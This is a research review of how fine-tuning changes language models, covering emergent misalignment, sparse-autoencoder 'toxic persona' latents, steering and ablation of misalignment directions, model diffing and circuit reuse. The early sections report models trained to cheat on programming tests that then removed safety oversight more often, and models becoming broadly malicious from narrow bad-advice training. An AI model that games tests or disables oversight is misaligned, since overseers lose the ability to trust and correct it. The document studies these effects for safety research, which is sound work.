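Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using ordinary pre-training text. They chose this model and data because they expected the features that matter for generalization to form during pre-training. They then applied the same autoencoder to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. Because the autoencoder was trained on the base model, it could miss features that fine-tuning created.

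The researchers run both models on the evaluation questions, calculate how much each latent's average activation has changed, and rank the latents by their increase. They then steer with the top-ranked latents to find those that make the original model misbehave when added and the fine-tuned model behave better when subtracted. Finally, they read the texts on which these latents activate most strongly to work out what each one represents.

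From the ranking of 2.1 million latents, Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 that had risen most. They steered GPT-4o with each in turn, adding its direction at every token at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent. They then selected the ten latents with the strongest effect.

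The most powerful of the ten latents ranked tenth by increase. In pre-training text it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreak prompts that ask the assistant to play a character without rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic characters in fiction.

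### What the toxic persona latent can do

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o raised its misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent, about as high as training on bad advice did. The next three latents produced scores of 43, 38 and 23 percent, and the weakest five stayed below 10. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. According to OpenAI, this removed almost all the misalignment from the insecure-code model but not from the model trained on bad legal advice.

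The latent's activation also distinguished the misaligned models from the others, rising more in every model trained on wrong answers than in any model trained on correct ones. This is partly because Wang and colleagues found the latent by ranking latents by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models. But the ranking did not include the models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the latent's activation distinguished those from the well-behaved models too.

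In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. When only 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, the latent's activation rose substantially, but the misalignment score on the behavioural test was still 0 percent. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent were incorrect for health advice and 75 percent for code. An average activation can register a small shift towards malice that a score counting only clearly malicious answers would miss.

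The researchers found a similar result in a version of GPT-4o they had trained to cheat on programming tests. It too scored 0 percent on the main evaluation, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. More specific tests showed a difference in behaviour. Given an opportunity to remove safety oversight, the cheating model did so in 46 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the honest one.

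Misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code, which had a misalignment score of 17.7 percent on the main evaluation, and trained it further on secure code. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, the score had fallen to 0.1 percent. Correct advice from an unrelated domain, health, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5 percent after 35 steps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, where well-behaved examples from most tasks brought misalignment close to zero whichever task had caused it.

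Fast reversal would make sense if training had turned up one feature that further training could turn down again. But it is weak evidence for this by itself, because a short period of training might also suppress a widespread change. In one case, Rao and colleagues found that answer length explained much of the reversal. Their misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B seemed to recover after 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they matched the lengths.

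The recovery in GPT-4o was also incomplete, as some misbehaviours outside the main evaluation had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent remained above its starting level. Retraining had evidently reduced the general malice without removing all the effects of the original training.

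### Misbehaviour that no single latent reproduces

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 12 kinds of misbehaviour and found that different latents were responsible for different kinds. The table gives some of their results as the percentage of answers showing each misbehaviour. The last column gives the range across the eight advice models.

| Misbehaviour | Toxic persona added | Sarcasm/satire added | Scathing review added | Trained on bad advice |
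|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 43 | 10 | 83–96 |
| Making up facts | 16 | 81 | 30 | 98–100 |
| Giving wrong factual answers | 0 | 22 | 4 | 61–92 |
| Ranking résumés incorrectly | 0 | 20 | 77 | 0–67 |

No model's profile matched that of any single latent. The toxic persona latent reproduced much of the illegal advice but none of the factual errors, even though the models had learned their misbehaviour from factually wrong advice. None of the ten latents raised factual errors above 22 percent. The selection method may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues chose the ten for producing malice, so they would have excluded a latent that only made GPT-4o inaccurate.

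The mixture of active latents also depended on the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice increased the activation of latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, and training on subtly wrong advice increased the activation of one for understatement. Models with a more active sarcasm-in-fiction latent gave more absurd answers. A short list of features may therefore be enough to describe each model, but the list varies across models.

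These latents were also not the ones that changed most. Nine others rose more than the toxic persona latent on the evaluation questions, and 57 rose more when the researchers measured activations on the training data instead. In an appendix added later, they also found assistant-related latents that had fallen. The experiments support the claim that a few features control the malicious behaviour, which is narrower than the claim that fine-tuning changed only a few features.

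### Persona features in open-weight models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a partial replication on two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers averaged each model's activations at the last token before the response and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then examined the 200 latents, out of 131,072, whose directions were most similar to this difference. In Llama these included latents for evil personas, psychological manipulation and fraud, and in Qwen they included latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

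They then selected ten relevant latents in each model and removed them at a single layer. The rate of misaligned answers fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained.

The published similarities let us estimate how much of the average change these latents represent. The squared cosine between a latent's direction and the average change is the share of the change's squared length that lies along that direction. The most similar of the ten Llama latents has a cosine of 0.134, so its share is 1.8 percent. If the ten directions were perpendicular to each other, together they would account for about 11 percent of the squared length in Llama and 9 percent in Qwen. A small part of the change in activations therefore seems to have a large influence on misalignment.

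The lists were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama appeared every time, including all ten of the selected ones. In Qwen, 158 of the top 200 appeared every time, but only five of the selected ten did.

Many of these latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, although the increase was usually smaller, so they may not be specific to misalignment. The researchers suggest, with very little confidence, that chat models normally suppress such features and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression.

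### Rank-1 adapters and a shared misalignment direction

Another way to test the view is to restrict training to a concentrated change. A rank-1 LoRA adapter can add only multiples of one vector to a layer's output, so the direction of the change is the same for every token and only its amount varies.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix could make a model broadly misaligned. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect by training a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. They used a large scaling factor, so the change had only one direction but was not necessarily small. The responses of later layers to what the adapter adds also need not lie along one direction. The result shows that a rank-1 change is enough to cause broad misalignment, but not that ordinary fine-tuning,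 which has many more directions available, makes a similar change.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with nine rank-1 adapters and sorted its answers into aligned and misaligned ones. They then averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. As Wang and colleagues summarise the results, adding this mean-difference direction to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Ablation here means replacing each activation h with

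h − (h · v) v,

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. For example, if v = (1,0), the activation (3,4) becomes (0,4).

The direction also transferred to models with higher-rank adapters and different training data, which suggests that fine-tuning tends to learn the same direction even when it could learn another. Directions extracted from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Nadaf compared three published models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Nadaf also prevented misalignment by keeping a small set of persona directions out of the activations throughout training, but removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 percent of its misalignment.

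*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports some overlap between three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B in their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers ranked each model's heads by their contribution to a misalignment direction, and three of the top five locations were the same in all three models.

The agreement is much weaker when the training data differ in format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that in Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

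Li and colleagues then ablated the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. The model's misalignment rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent, whereas ablating its own direction reduced misalignment to 1.30 percent. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore hold mainly among similar datasets.

Two mean-difference directions can share a feature even if their cosine similarity is low. Suppose the medical direction is (1,2,0) and the code direction is (1,0,2), where the first coordinate is malice and the other two reflect the format of the answers. Both include malice, but their cosine similarity is only 1/5. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate features that a mean difference combines, which might be why the toxic persona latent could influence both code and advice models in GPT-4o. A shared feature would not explain why ablating the code direction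 made the medical model worse.

### Why training might settle on a concentrated change

Training lowers a model's loss on the training examples, and when those examples are bad advice, one way to lower it is to become generally malicious. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. A model can therefore lower its loss on wrong advice by activating a feature it already has, before it learns anything specific about medicine or cars.

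Wang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning also support this view. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so they infer that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The written reasoning of some of the trained models described them as having a "bad boy persona".

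None of this explains why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice in only one domain. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well. To discourage any change outside medicine, they added a penalty to the training loss for KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on text from other domains. With this penalty the model learned the narrow behaviour, so a narrow solution exists and training can find it.

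They then compared the narrow solution with the general one that training finds without the penalty. The general solution was more efficient, with a lower loss on the medical data for a parameter change of the same size. It was also more stable, as its loss increased more slowly when they added noise to the learned parameters. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment.

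To see the difference in efficiency, suppose a model can change in two ways. A general change of size g makes bad answers more likely by 4g on every topic, because the model already has a strong feature for malice. A topic-specific change of size s makes them more likely by s on medical questions and less likely by s on all others. To fit the training data, the total increase on medical questions must be 4, so 4g + s = 4.

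A purely narrow solution must also leave other topics unchanged, so 4g − s = 0. This gives g = 0.5 and s = 2, a change of length √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06. The shortest change that satisfies the training data alone is g ≈ 0.94 and s ≈ 0.24. Its length is about 0.97, less than half that of the narrow solution, but it increases bad answers on other topics by about 3.5. Training that favours small changes would therefore produce broad misalignment even though nothing in the data requires it.

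Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternatives to the general solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general while achieving a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the idea that training favors the general solution, but other changes to training might still produce such a run.

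The preference probably depends on which features the model already has. If the topic-specific change in the example above were as powerful as the general one, the requirement would become 4g + 4s = 4. The shortest solution would then be g = s = 0.5, and its effect on other topics would be 4g − 4s = 0. A model with a strong feature for the property that distinguishes its training data could learn the narrow behaviour with a small change.

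Li and colleagues' results on format would fit this explanation. On average, the same content produced about half as much misalignment when they presented it as code instead of advice, and a language model can easily distinguish code from conversation. They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved more on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. This is compatible with a change along a single direction, because even a rank-1 adapter acts more strongly on some inputs than on others.

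## The view that the change is spread across many features

The case for a diffuse change rests mainly on chat assistants. The ordinary post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant teaches it many things at once, including how to take turns in a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests, whereas the training that causes emergent misalignment is narrow. Anthropic, introducing a tool that compares models with different architectures, warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model. But the number of features depends heavily on the dictionary, so a better test is how much of the new behaviour a short list of them can reproduce.

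### Adding chosen latents to the base model

Minder and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 2B with the hybrid model described earlier, using 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the responses. All 73,728 latents in the dictionary together closed at most 59 percent of the KL gap over full responses and 78 percent over the early tokens.

They then split the 3,176 most chat-specific latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder in half. On the early tokens, the more chat-specific half closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent.

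Either side of the dispute can cite this result. The better half contains 1,588 latents, about 2 percent of the dictionary, and achieves almost two thirds of what the whole dictionary does. But 1,588 is far more than the ten latents Wang and colleagues singled out in GPT-4o, and few of them are new to the chat model. Only 134 latents in this crosscoder count as chat-only by the usual cut-off. At least 1,454 of the 1,588 have a base decoder at least a fifth as long as their chat decoder, so the base model also represents most of these concepts to some degree.

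### Why two shares can add up to more than 100 percent

The crosscoder's latents also miss much of the difference between the two models. Dumas and colleagues divided the difference in activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the remaining error, then patched each part separately into the base model's activation. Each part closed about 60 percent of the gap.

The two parts sum exactly to the full difference, so patching both would close the whole gap. Their separate shares can still sum to 120 percent because KL divergence does not grow in proportion to distance. For small differences it grows roughly with the square of the distance that remains. Call the reconstructed part r and the error e. Patching r leaves e still missing, and patching e leaves r missing, so

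share closed by r ≈ 1 − ‖e‖² / ‖r + e‖²

share closed by e ≈ 1 − ‖r‖² / ‖r + e‖²

where the lengths measure effects on the model's predictions. If r = (3,0) and e = (0,3), each closes 50 percent. If r = (2,1) and e = (1,2), the full difference is (3,3) again, but each part now closes 1 − 5/18, or 72 percent. The sum exceeds 100 percent whenever the two parts push the predictions in partly the same direction.

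On this approximation, two shares of 60 percent imply a cosine similarity of 0.25 between the effects of the reconstruction and the error. The error therefore contains more of the kind of change that the latents capture, along with other changes that they miss, so the crosscoder has not separated the behaviour from the noise.

### Diffuse change or poor dictionary

Dumas and colleagues repeated the test with a diff-SAE, a dictionary trained directly on the difference, and it did much better than the crosscoder. Its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap, and its error closed 30 percent. The models and the layer were the same, so the crosscoder itself must account for much of what it missed.

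Kassem and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ten narrowly trained models, where they knew what the training had changed. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder found a latent for the trained behaviour in five of the ten models when it could use 200 latents at a time, and in four when it could use 400. A crosscoder with designated shared features found such a latent in six of the ten, and their own design found one in all ten. If a method fails to find a short list of changed features, that is therefore weak evidence that no such list exists.

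A better dictionary does not necessarily produce a short list of latents, though. Dumas and colleagues used Latent Scaling to rank the diff-SAE's latents by how specific they were to the chat model. Because this diff-SAE had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, they also trained one with only 2,304 latents, the number of dimensions in Gemma's activations. Latents with a ratio below 0.3, which are nearly absent from the base model, closed 37 percent of the gap. Latents below 0.6 closed 55 percent, and all the latents together closed 82 percent.

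More than half of the recovery therefore depended on latents that are not strongly specific to the chat model. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the change is spread across many features, because the dictionary captures most of the behavioural difference. The result suggests that chat training adjusts the strength of many directions that the base model already uses.

The control does not show how many latents the change requires. The small diff-SAE was set to use 100 active latents per token, and a BatchTopK dictionary uses its full allowance even if fewer would be enough. The thresholds also sort latents by how specific they are to the chat model, and a specific latent can have little effect. A more decisive test would add latents in order of their effect and plot the share of the gap closed against the number added. A poor dictionary would lower the curve's final height,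 while a change spread across many latents would make the curve rise slowly.

### Few features per token, many in total

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, came closer to such a test by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on another model's transcripts to reason at length. Their method concerns the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They placed a sparse network, called an adapter, next to each of the base model's MLPs and trained it to supply the difference between that MLP's output and the reasoning model's. Each adapter had 8,192 features, for a total of about 229,000 across 28 layers.

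Without adapters, a hybrid that combined the base model's MLPs with the rest of the reasoning model disagreed with the reasoning model about the most likely next token 28.5 percent of the time. The sparsest adapters reduced this to 13.6 percent with an average of 0.1 active features per layer, or fewer than three per token across the whole model. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly, which Hu and colleagues treated as the best achievable result, reduced it to 8.5 percent, so the sparsest adapters provided about three quarters of the possible improvement.

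The change is concentrated on any one token but spread out over a body of text, because different features are active on different tokens. This is like the example in which the difference pointed along a different axis on each of four texts. Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 features from a somewhat denser set of adapters. About 48 percent looked like ordinary language features, 37 percent concerned technical subjects such as math and code, and only 8.6 percent were obviously related to reasoning.

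Hu and colleagues traced even a single habit of the reasoning model, often interrupting itself with "wait", to 5,623 features. Removing them reduced the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and adding them to the hybrid raised it from almost zero to 8.2. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Some of the 5,623 are probably unnecessary, because most were chosen only because "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens they promoted most.

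Other results suggest that some effects of ordinary training depend on far fewer features. Shi and colleagues studied two Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and looked for features that helped them with questions outside mathematics. They used questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features that had become much more active on all five tasks, 50 in one model and 16 in the other. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on 14 to 46 percent of the questions, depending on the model and task. Some of this loss may have nothing to do with these particular features, because the trained models had answered every question correctly and any disturbance could only lower their scores. The models also still answered most of the questions correctly, which suggests that the improvement does not depend on these features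 alone.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports an even more compact result for models that give in to a misleading cue in the question. The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the answer position in one early layer. Adding this single direction to the base model made it give in at a rate of 0.87 on new questions, compared with 0.78 for the fine-tuned model. Like other directions found by subtraction, this one may combine several features. The result also covers only one of the many behaviours that fine-tuning changes.

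### Early tokens, template tokens and layers

A change can involve many features and still be concentrated at a few token positions. In Gemma, these are mainly the template tokens and the early response tokens, and patching the template tokens alone closed about half of the gap on the early response tokens. The crosscoder also captures the change much better on these early tokens, where its error performed more than twice as badly as its reconstruction.

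Minder and colleagues found that 67 percent of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder had at least a third of their activations on template tokens. The chat-specific latents and the template tokens may therefore capture largely the same part of the change, one by feature and the other by position. If so, the results from patching each are not independent evidence that the change is concentrated, and the gap that remains after patching either one comes from changes that are harder to locate.

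Reinforcement learning can produce an even more uneven pattern. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. On solutions to competition math problems, next-token predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83 percent of positions in one version and more than 98 percent in the other. The changes were largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise at the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed predictions at many more positions throughout the response.

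Some of this sparsity comes from the text itself, because many tokens in a mathematical solution are nearly certain given what precedes them. The team found that most of the unchanged positions were of this kind. But the few changed positions matter. When the base model wrote the solutions and the less altered of the two trained versions chose about 4 percent of the tokens, accuracy rose from 8 percent to over 25 percent, which matched the trained version. The improvement therefore comes from particular token choices, but the experiment does not show how many features produced those choices, and the features could be different at every position.

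The chat model's behaviour also seems to come from more than one layer. Dumas and colleagues replaced more and more of Gemma's base layers with the corresponding chat layers, a technique called layer stitching, and the model changed gradually. With half of the layers replaced, it had begun to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained it, it answered at early stages that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25, out of 26.

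Dumas and colleagues suggest that the chat layers had represented the idea of being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the most famous chatbot in their training data. If so, chat training put the general role and the specific identity at different depths. But the observation is informal, and a stitched model may behave oddly just because its layers were not trained together.

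### One direction in early layers, several in late ones

The spread of a change can also vary with depth in the model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. Chopra subtracted the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned model and used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which the difference varied most from token to token. The table gives the share of the variance along the leading direction.

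| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Calling software tools | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| School mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |

The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of variance along direction i. In the mathematics model, it must be close to 2 at layer 7. At layer 22 it must be between about 6 and 34, depending on how the remaining variance is distributed. The change at layer 22 is clearly more spread out, but even 34 directions are few in a space of 1,152 dimensions.

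These figures leave out any shift that was identical on every token, because Chopra subtracted the average difference before looking for directions. Such a shift would be as concentrated as a change can be. The leading direction at layer 7 may also reflect a few coordinates with extreme values, like those Elhage and colleagues found, rather than a concept.

The activations as a whole seemed to change little, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to the originals. When Chopra passed them through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between the latents fell as low as 0.56. This contrast is less striking given that two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28 percent of that length. A shift of this size can push many latents across the thresholds at which they turn on or off.

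Chopra moved the original activations along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted descriptions of the most affected latents into seven categories. One category, "collateral", covered narrow topics with no apparent connection to the training. It made up 50 percent of the most affected latents for mathematics at layer 7 and 40 percent for tool calling. At layer 22, features related to code were the largest group in the mathematics and sentence-judgement models, although neither task involved code.

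Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, which would support the diffuse view. But the lists contain only ten latents for each direction that switched unusually many, so the 50 percent for mathematics means five latents. The language model was also instructed to choose "collateral" for anything unrelated to an assistant's abilities. A large dictionary probably contains many such latents, so even a random selection might include a high share of them.

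At layer 22, the collateral share also fell when the dictionary grew from 16,000 latents to 262,000, from 42.5 to 12 percent for tool calling and from 40 to 10 percent for refusals. The smaller dictionary may have merged unrelated concepts. But the share did not fall for sentence judgement at layer 22, and it did not fall consistently at layer 7, so dictionary size may not explain all of the apparent side effects.

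### A change with no exclusive latents

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examines a smaller step in post-training. It compares the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further by SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. The extra training raised the model's overall rating by 20 points on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Yet none of the 114,688 latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder were exclusive to either model. Most latents had a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.6, which means that the shorter of their two decoders was at most 40 percent shorter than the other.

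A diffuse change would look like this, with many shared latents slightly stronger or weaker and none new. Boughorbel and colleagues offer another explanation, that SimPO works within a "narrow behavioral subspace" and adjusts the model's preferences without creating new representations. The two explanations are compatible if the subspace contains many features. The crosscoder could also have missed a few small, exclusive latents because it is biased towards shared ones.

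The researchers then compared each model with the original pretrained Gemma. They found 113 latents specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO model, sorted them by topic, and reported large shifts between the two lists. For example, the share of latents for linguistic capabilities rose 43.8 percent, from 6.25 to 8.99 percent, but these shares match 7 latents out of 112 and 8 out of 89. The reported 32.8 percent increase in safety features likewise matches a change from 18 latents to 19. Differences this small could easily come from training the two crosscoders separately, so they are poor evidence that SimPO changed a few specific capabilities.

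### How much of the spread is run-to-run noise

Some of the apparently diffuse change may come from randomness in a single training run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same examples with different random seeds. They used fixed sparse autoencoders to record which latents at layer 14 were active together with which latents at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links for each model. They measured the distance between two models as the number of links found in only one of them divided by the number found in at least one.

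The fine-tuned models were at distances of 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. These distances mean that each run replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, and that any two runs differed in about 180. If all the runs made a common set of changes and their remaining changes did not overlap, then about 90 of each run's 300 replacements were specific to that run. On this estimate, around 30 percent of the measured change would not reappear if someone repeated the training.

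The remaining 70 percent is still a real effect of the training, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The result was much less clear for DPO, a preference-training method related to SimPO, where two runs were nearly as far from each other as either was from the base model. Most comparisons of ordinary post-training use a single fine-tuned model, so they cannot separate the many small changes that training reliably causes from those that depend on the random seed.

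## The view that training changes when old features are used

Training can change a model's behavior without adding new features, by changing what triggers an old feature, how strongly it fires, or how later layers respond to it. If most fine-tuning works this way, a search for features unique to the fine-tuned model will miss most of the change. Kassem and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together.

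### Small changes around old abilities

Some of the early evidence came from models simple enough for researchers to know in advance what they could do. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in strings. In one version, the model had to count a's in 99.9 percent of the counting examples and b's in the other 0.1 percent. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always had one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's as before and adding one.

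After fine-tuning, the model performed badly when asked to count a's. Jain and colleagues searched for neurons whose removal would restore this skill, and removing 5 to 15 was enough if the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate. The new skill declined as the old one returned. They called the removed part a "wrapper", a small addition that changes the output of an ability without changing the ability itself. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could also still recover the number of a's after fine-tuning.

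They also tried reverse fine-tuning, which means retraining the model on its original task to see how quickly the skill returns. Relearning to count a's took about 3,000 steps, modestly fewer than the 4,500 for a model that had never learned to do it. When b's had been common in the original training, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then reversed the training. In two of the models, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12 percent to 44 and 56 percent within 30 steps. A control model whose pre-training data contained no twists also started at 12 percent but reached only 31 percent. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept some of what they needed to write twists.

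The counting result depends partly on the shortcut in the fine-tuning data. When Jain and colleagues removed the shortcut from a similar task and raised the learning rate, fine-tuning did change which letters the model attended to.

### The same circuit with more parts

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which Llama-7B reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model kept its full accuracy of 66 percent when they replaced the outputs of all but 72 attention heads with averages.

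They then tested the same 72 heads in other fine-tuned versions of Llama. One of these, Goat-7B, had been trained on arithmetic, which raised accuracy on the box task from the original model's 66 percent to 82 percent. The 72 heads alone reached 73 percent. That is 89 percent of Goat's full accuracy, but the heads account for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained.

Prakash and colleagues searched for Goat's own circuit and found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Copying the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object's name from Goat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, so Llama could use the improved outputs without fine-tuning.

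An obvious objection is that Llama could already do the task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of math problem on which the original models did poorly. During fine-tuning, connections between components entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of the components, and the researchers concluded that new circuits had formed. The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. Connecting old components in a new way could also count as reuse, so whether the circuit is new depends on whether one counts features or the links between them.

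### Toxic neurons that stop firing

In one example of reuse, from preference training, the change is spread out. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Lee and colleagues identified neurons whose vectors promote insults and obscenities, then compared them before and after training.

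Training reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. The toxic neurons fired less because small changes in earlier layers had moved the activations away from the region that triggers them. To check this, the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

Lee later co-wrote *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which found this account incomplete. The team set the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four original models to their activation levels after DPO. This produced 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17 percent in Mistral-7B and about 3 percent or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

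The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Just over half of the neurons pushed the activations away from toxicity, and the others pushed them towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity, two models became less toxic than they had with DPO, and the other two got at least 85 percent of DPO's reduction. Reuse can therefore be concentrated in a few neurons, as with the wrapper of 5 to 15 neurons, or spread across many, as it is here.

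Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training objective, since DPO discourages large departures from the original model and ordinary fine-tuning does not. To see why this could matter, suppose training has to move the activations by 1 along some direction. It could change one neuron's contribution by 1, or change 10,000 neurons' contributions by 0.0001 each. The sum of the squared changes is 1 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, so a penalty on squared changes strongly favours spreading the change across many neurons.

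### Old directions in reasoning models

Reasoning models often backtrack, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek's R1 model. They ran both the base model and this fine-tuned version on the same transcripts. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over the full transcripts.

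The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the two were about equally effective. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently computes a signal that only the reasoning model acts on, so a list of new features would omit that signal.

Ward and colleagues present this as only part of the mechanism. The direction is active on a lot of text where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. They suggest that several such signals work together.

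In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to reconstruct nine reasoning models from their base models. For each reasoning model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 5 to 15 latents on the model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Each latent represents a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the token the reasoning model would write next.

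In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. When the two models disagree about the next token, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a type of step, and the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, the base model must already have been capable of most of the steps.

For the four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap in math accuracy while steering only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The largest improved from 61 to 82 percent on the MATH500 test, where the reasoning model scored 96. For the four models trained on another model's transcripts, the hybrids closed only 11 percent of the gap on average. The choice of step type matters, since choosing it at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28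 percent in the two models tested.

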